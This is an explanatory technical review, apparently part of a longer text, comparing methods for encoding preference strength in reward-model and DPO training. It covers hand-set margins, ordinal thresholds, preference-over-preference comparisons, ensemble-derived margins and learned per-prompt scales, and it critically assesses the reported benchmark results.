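The MMPO paper also tested whether softer targets help when they don't depend on the grade. It reduced the target's certainty by the same small amount for every pair. With each of the two amounts tried, the model scored 7.12 on the GPT-4 ratings, below ordinary DPO. This suggests that MMPO's improvement came from matching the target to the difference in quality.

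Another check suggests that the scores are imprecise. Removing the 6% of pairs with equal GPT-4 ratings lowered ordinary DPO's score from 7.40 to 6.93. Equal pairs with an arbitrary winner should contribute little, so a drop that large probably reflects variation between training runs. The drop is more than three times MMPO's lead of 0.13.

Kim and colleagues also used MMPO to train separate reward models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 74.6 on RewardBench, compared with 73.3 for the ordinary loss, though it scored 6 points lower on reasoning. They then used each reward model to select the best of up to 256 responses. The quality of the selected response peaked at 64 candidates with the ordinary reward model but kept improving with MMPO, which suggests that the softer targets led to fewer undeservedly high scores.

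## Can the meaning of each strength grade be learned from data?

Developers have to guess how large a margin each grade deserves, because the words "slightly better" and "much better" don't imply particular numbers, such as 1 and 3. Meta's two sets of margins, for instance, gave almost the same accuracy. A developer who adds a grade, rewords one or hires annotators with different habits has to guess again. Statisticians usually avoid such guesses with ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between ordered categories from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models.

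### Fitting thresholds and scores together

Their loss comes directly from the noisy-difference model, in which each grade covers an interval of perceived differences. If that interval runs from a lower threshold a to an upper threshold b, then

P(grade) = σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap),

and the loss is −log P(grade). A scale with a tie and three grades in each direction has six thresholds. With a tie and no grades there are only two, and the model is Rao and Kupper's.

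The table shows the probabilities for invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Gap in favour of Response 1 | Response 2 better (any grade) | Tie | Response 1 slightly better | Response 1 better | Response 1 much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 19% | 73% |

Training works in the opposite direction, adjusting the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. The inner thresholds have to be near ±0.5 if annotators call equally good responses a tie 24% of the time, and near ±1.1 if they do so half the time.

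Unlike a margin, an interval can have an upper end. With these thresholds, a "slightly better" label pushes the scores apart until the gap reaches 1, the middle of its interval. At a gap of 3, it pulls them together with a strength of 0.74, whereas Meta's loss with a margin of 1 still pushes them apart with a strength of 0.12. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(gap − 3), the same as Meta's loss with a margin of 3. For this grade, ordinal regression therefore learns a margin, which is the lower threshold.

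Afsharrad and colleagues tested three versions. The symmetric version makes the thresholds mirror each other, so "much better" requires the same gap whichever response wins. They proved that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the labels. The asymmetric version fits all six thresholds separately, which would let it account for a habit such as favouring the response on the right. The third version, called the all-threshold loss, does not use probabilities and instead adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. The researchers also derived a version for DPO but did not test it.

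### Why the thresholds need a penalty

A reward model can lower this loss just by multiplying all its scores and thresholds by the same number. Suppose it scores the responses in a "slightly better" pair 1 point apart, in the middle of that label's interval from 0.5 to 1.5. It then gives the label a probability of 24%. Doubling every score and threshold raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%, although the responses stay in the same order. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls in the right interval, scaling up further always lowers the loss, so no finite set of thresholds is best.

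Disagreement between annotators would normally prevent this stretching, because it can't make two conflicting labels on one pair both highly probable. But the HelpSteer datasets mostly provide one averaged label per pair, and a large model can memorise many of them. When the researchers trained without a safeguard, the thresholds kept growing throughout the run.

Their solution is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This also limits the size of the scores, since the gaps between them have to fit between the thresholds. The best λ was between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset, so the developer still has to choose λ.

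That choice also affects what the learned thresholds mean. A stronger penalty pulls them towards zero, so a threshold of 1.5 depends partly on λ. Since a HelpSteer label is a rounded average of about three people's grades, the thresholds apply to those averages rather than to any one annotator's idea of "slightly better".

### Tests against the hand-set losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 in turn. They compared their three versions with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

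| Dataset and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric | Asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
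| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |

The symmetric version came first in three of the six settings, and a hand-set loss did in the other three. On HelpSteer2 with Zephyr, the symmetric version tied for last. It led in four of the six settings on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences in style. Averaged over all six settings, it beat the best hand-set loss by just under 2 points on RewardBench and by 1 point on RM-Bench.

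Each score comes from a single training run, and an experiment with noisy labels indicates how much runs can vary. The researchers moved some of the HelpSteer2 labels by one grade, up or down with equal probability, and retrained the symmetric Llama model. It scored 84.3 with the original labels, 82.8 with a quarter of them moved, 82.9 with half, 80.8 with three quarters and 84.6 with all of them. Moving every label should not give a better score than moving three quarters, so the 3.8-point difference is probably chance, and it is larger than any winner's lead in the table.

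These shifts go both ways at random, although the paper calls the noise systematic and says the learned thresholds absorb it. A strict annotator would instead shift grades consistently towards the weak end. The shifts also never reverse a preference, because a "slightly better" label can at worst become a tie. The experiment suggests that grades can be imprecise without doing much harm, but it doesn't show that one set of thresholds would suit two vendors whose annotators use the scale differently.

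Replacing labels with random ones lowered the score more. It fell to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 with half, 72.2 with three quarters, and 53.2, close to guessing, with all of them.

### Predicting the grade itself

A model with thresholds can predict both the winner and the strength grade. Afsharrad and colleagues claim that about 85% of its predictions on held-out data are within one level of the true grade. That figure comes from the Llama model's results on HelpSteer3 validation data during training, where about 55% of predictions were exactly right. Their table of test results gives a lower figure of 72.5% for 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, with 29.7% exactly right. On the HelpSteer2 pairs it had trained on, the model was within one level 95.7% of the time.

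A model can often get within one level of the correct label without distinguishing between strength grades. If it names the right winner and always answers "better", it is within one level whether the label is "slightly better", "better" or "much better". This would work well on most of HelpSteer3, where labels cluster around −2 and 2. On HelpSteer2, a model that always answered "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level on every "slightly better" pair. The 29.7% is therefore a modest improvement over always answering "tie".

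The researchers also tested whether developers could train with a hand-set loss first and fit the thresholds afterwards. The best result was 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one level, much worse than fitting everything together. The 16.1% is also worse than always answering "tie", which suggests a problem with the fit. The thresholds were fitted to training pairs, where a reward model that has memorised the labels probably produces larger reward gaps than on new pairs. Fitting them to held-out pairs might make up part of the difference.

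The largest reported benefit is smaller mistakes. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave the wrong response the higher score 433 times, by an average of 3.83 points. The symmetric version did so 282 times, by an average of 0.50 points and never by more than about 2.5. The paper concludes that the symmetric version's mistakes are far less confident.

Much of that reduction could come from the penalty, which shrinks all the gaps, whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly. If the ordinary model's correct gaps were also about eight times as large, its wrong gaps would be no worse in proportion, and a developer could get the same effect by dividing its scores by eight. A fair comparison would divide the size of each model's wrong gaps by its typical gap. The error counts are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark table. If RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, 433 errors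 make the ordinary model 85.5% accurate, which is higher than the symmetric version's reported average of 84.3%. That average weights the four categories equally, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Developers can also avoid grades. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing an annotator two comparisons that already have winners and asking which preference is stronger. One comparison might be the renewable-energy pair, and the other might be between a response that gives a correct dose of a medicine and one that gives a dangerous dose. Two annotators with different ideas of "much better" could still agree that the preference for the correct dose is stronger.

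The gap of the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger pair − gap of the weaker pair).

If the model currently scores the renewable-energy responses 0.5 apart, the medicine pair gets a margin of 0.5. The margin changes as training changes the scores, but each training step treats it as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues used the method in DPO. To keep training stable, they had to limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

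They tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. In random pairing, they drew twice as many pairs as there were preferences, so each preference appeared in about four pairs. Only the stronger preference in each pair is trained on, so a preference stronger than 95% of the others is trained on about 3.8 times on average, and one stronger than only 5% about 0.2 times. Random pairing therefore gives strong preferences extra weight and nearly discards the weakest, much as Meta did for Llama 3. In balanced pairing, every preference is the stronger one equally often.

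The first experiments used about 60,000 preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models scored the responses. The researchers used the score differences to work out which preference was stronger, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model six times with each method. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a separate reward model, UltraRM, scored the trained model's response higher than the response from ordinary DPO.

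| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Preference over preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |

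Balanced pairing predicted far more winners correctly, but its accuracy rose on pairs with small score differences and fell on pairs with large ones. It also led to worse responses than random pairing, which fits Meta's view that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most. The pattern was similar with an 8-billion-parameter model.

These results can't show that comparing preferences is a better way to question annotators. The answers came from the same scores the margin baseline used but contain less detail, so any advantage must come from how the training uses them. UltraRM is also an imperfect judge, since it was trained on UltraFeedback too and agreed with the language model GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts.

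A second experiment used real judgments from a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which compared random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. The researchers discarded its ties. The resulting model won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the model that used score differences as margins won 56.9%. But it predicted the winners of test pairs only about as accurately as ordinary DPO (63.0% against 62.8%), and all the methods scored between 73 and 74 on RewardBench.

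Some of the gain may come from extra training. With two comparisons per preference, the method trains on twice as many examples as the baselines. On the full dataset, Chittepu and colleagues gave the baselines a second pass through the data, and none reached 62.4%. They did not report this check for small datasets, where they claim the largest benefit. With 7,500 preferences, random pairing had a 77% win rate, compared with 60% for score-difference margins, but it needed at least four comparisons per preference. With one comparison per preference, and so the same amount of training, its win rate was only 57%.

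The answers sometimes mattered little, which is another reason for caution. The researchers added errors that were most common when two preferences were similarly strong. At the highest noise level, if strength is measured in UltraFeedback points, a preference 2 points stronger than another would be labelled as stronger only 53% of the time. Random pairing still won 59% of comparisons, against 56% at the lowest noise level. In a separate test that flipped labels regardless of strength, the win rate did fall as noise increased.

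No human annotators took part, so the time and money required are unknown, but the amount of reading can be estimated. Each question involves two prompts and four responses, twice as much text as an ordinary comparison. Two questions per preference therefore add four times the original reading, for a total of five times as much. A strength grade adds only a few seconds. Annotators could read less if, after each comparison, they said whether their preference was stronger than in the previous one. They would already have read both pairs, but this gives only one strength comparison per preference.

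### Margins from other reward models

Developers can estimate the strength of a preference without asking annotators to grade it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, shuffling the order of the training examples each time. They measured the strength of each preference as the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over the ten models. The preference for refusing to reveal a singer's home address over giving one had a strength of 9.16. Two nearly identical questions about a running plan were 0.003 apart.

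The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on the whole rated the response the annotator had rejected higher. To check these estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest values, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest values. The lowest values therefore seem to identify wrong labels quite well, at least by GPT-4's standard.

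The researchers then used the average gap as the margin. The printed formula puts it outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, but this is presumably a misprint. A negative margin weakens a suspect label's effect on training. At a margin of −5.86, the value for one pair they considered mislabelled, the push at equal scores drops to 0.003, from 0.50 with no margin.

Margins alone did not stop the reward model from learning the noise in the labels. Accuracy on the original validation labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, and it fluctuated on the labels that GPT-4 had checked. Combining margins with reversed or softened labels for the suspect pairs gave steadier results. The method needs little annotation, but all ten models are trained on the same choices of winner. If annotators favour long responses, the estimated margins will probably be biased towards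 them too. The data also don't include people's statements that a difference is trivial.

### A separate scale for each prompt

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also uses auxiliary models, but keeps the annotators' grades. It sets the margins by hand at 1, 2 and 3 and learns a scale for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2. The reasoning is that preferences are noisier on some prompts than on others, for instance when a request is unclear. The paper tests two places for the scale inside the logistic function:

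scale applied to the gap only: σ(gap / scale − margin)

scale applied to both: σ((gap − margin) / scale).

With a margin of 2, the first formula requires a score gap of 4 when the scale is 2, but only 1 when the scale is 0.5. The second formula requires a gap of 2 at any scale, but the scale changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap. When the two scores are equal, the gradient's magnitude is 1.96 at a scale of 0.5 and 0.37 at a scale of 2.

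To learn the scales, the researchers divide the training prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They use each pilot to calculate reward gaps for the group it has not seen. They then train a small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt. The network generally gives a larger scale where the pilots' gaps fall short of the margins. The researchers hold this network fixed while they train the final model. A third version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length, because differences in length can otherwise distort the fitted scales.

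A large scale may mean that annotators were unsure or that the pilots do badly on that kind of prompt, and the method can't separate the two explanations. The paper proves when a prompt's scale could be determined from the margins under the second formula, even if the exact values inside the logistic function were known. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they could be differences between three fixed scores, and many different scales explain the data equally well. If all three margins are 1, they can't be such differences, and the scale can be determined. Adding the first two values inside the logistic function and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves −1/scale.

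A prompt's scale cannot be learned from one comparison, and most prompts have only one. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 training prompts meet the condition, and none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2 do. The scales therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption, built into the network, that prompts with similar features need similar scales.

The final models can still be better, and the paper tests this with win rates against ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. SimPO, in the last row, is a DPO variant that averages over length and ignores grades.

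| Training | 1-billion-parameter Llama | 8-billion-parameter Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins, no scale | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Scale applied to the gap only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Scale applied to gap and margin | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| Adjusted for length, scale fixed at 1 | – | 56.6% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |

On the larger model, the learned scale made little difference without the length adjustment. With the adjustment, it raised the win rate from 56.6% to 65.3%. In direct comparisons, the model with learned scales beat the one with a fixed scale 57.7% of the time. The 95% intervals are about ±3.4 points. The researchers had selected the 65.3% version on a separate set of 400 prompts, where it won 68.0%, so its win rate was similar on new prompts.

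One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged all of these comparisons, so a high win rate shows that this model scored the responses higher, and people might choose differently. The researchers also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4.1 compared responses to 805 instructions with those from GPT-4 Turbo. After an adjustment for length, the model with learned scales won 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the model with the scale fixed at 1, 16.4% for ordinary DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The model with learned scales ranked first under both judges, which makes that result more credible, but SimPO ranked second on the HelpSteer3 prompts and last of these four on AlpacaEval. Both judges are models, and each method had only one training run.

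The method also needs much more computation. The five pilots for the 8-billion-parameter model took 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model. The baselines had the same 150 final updates but no equivalent of the pilots, so the win rates don't show whether learning the scales is the best use of the extra computation.
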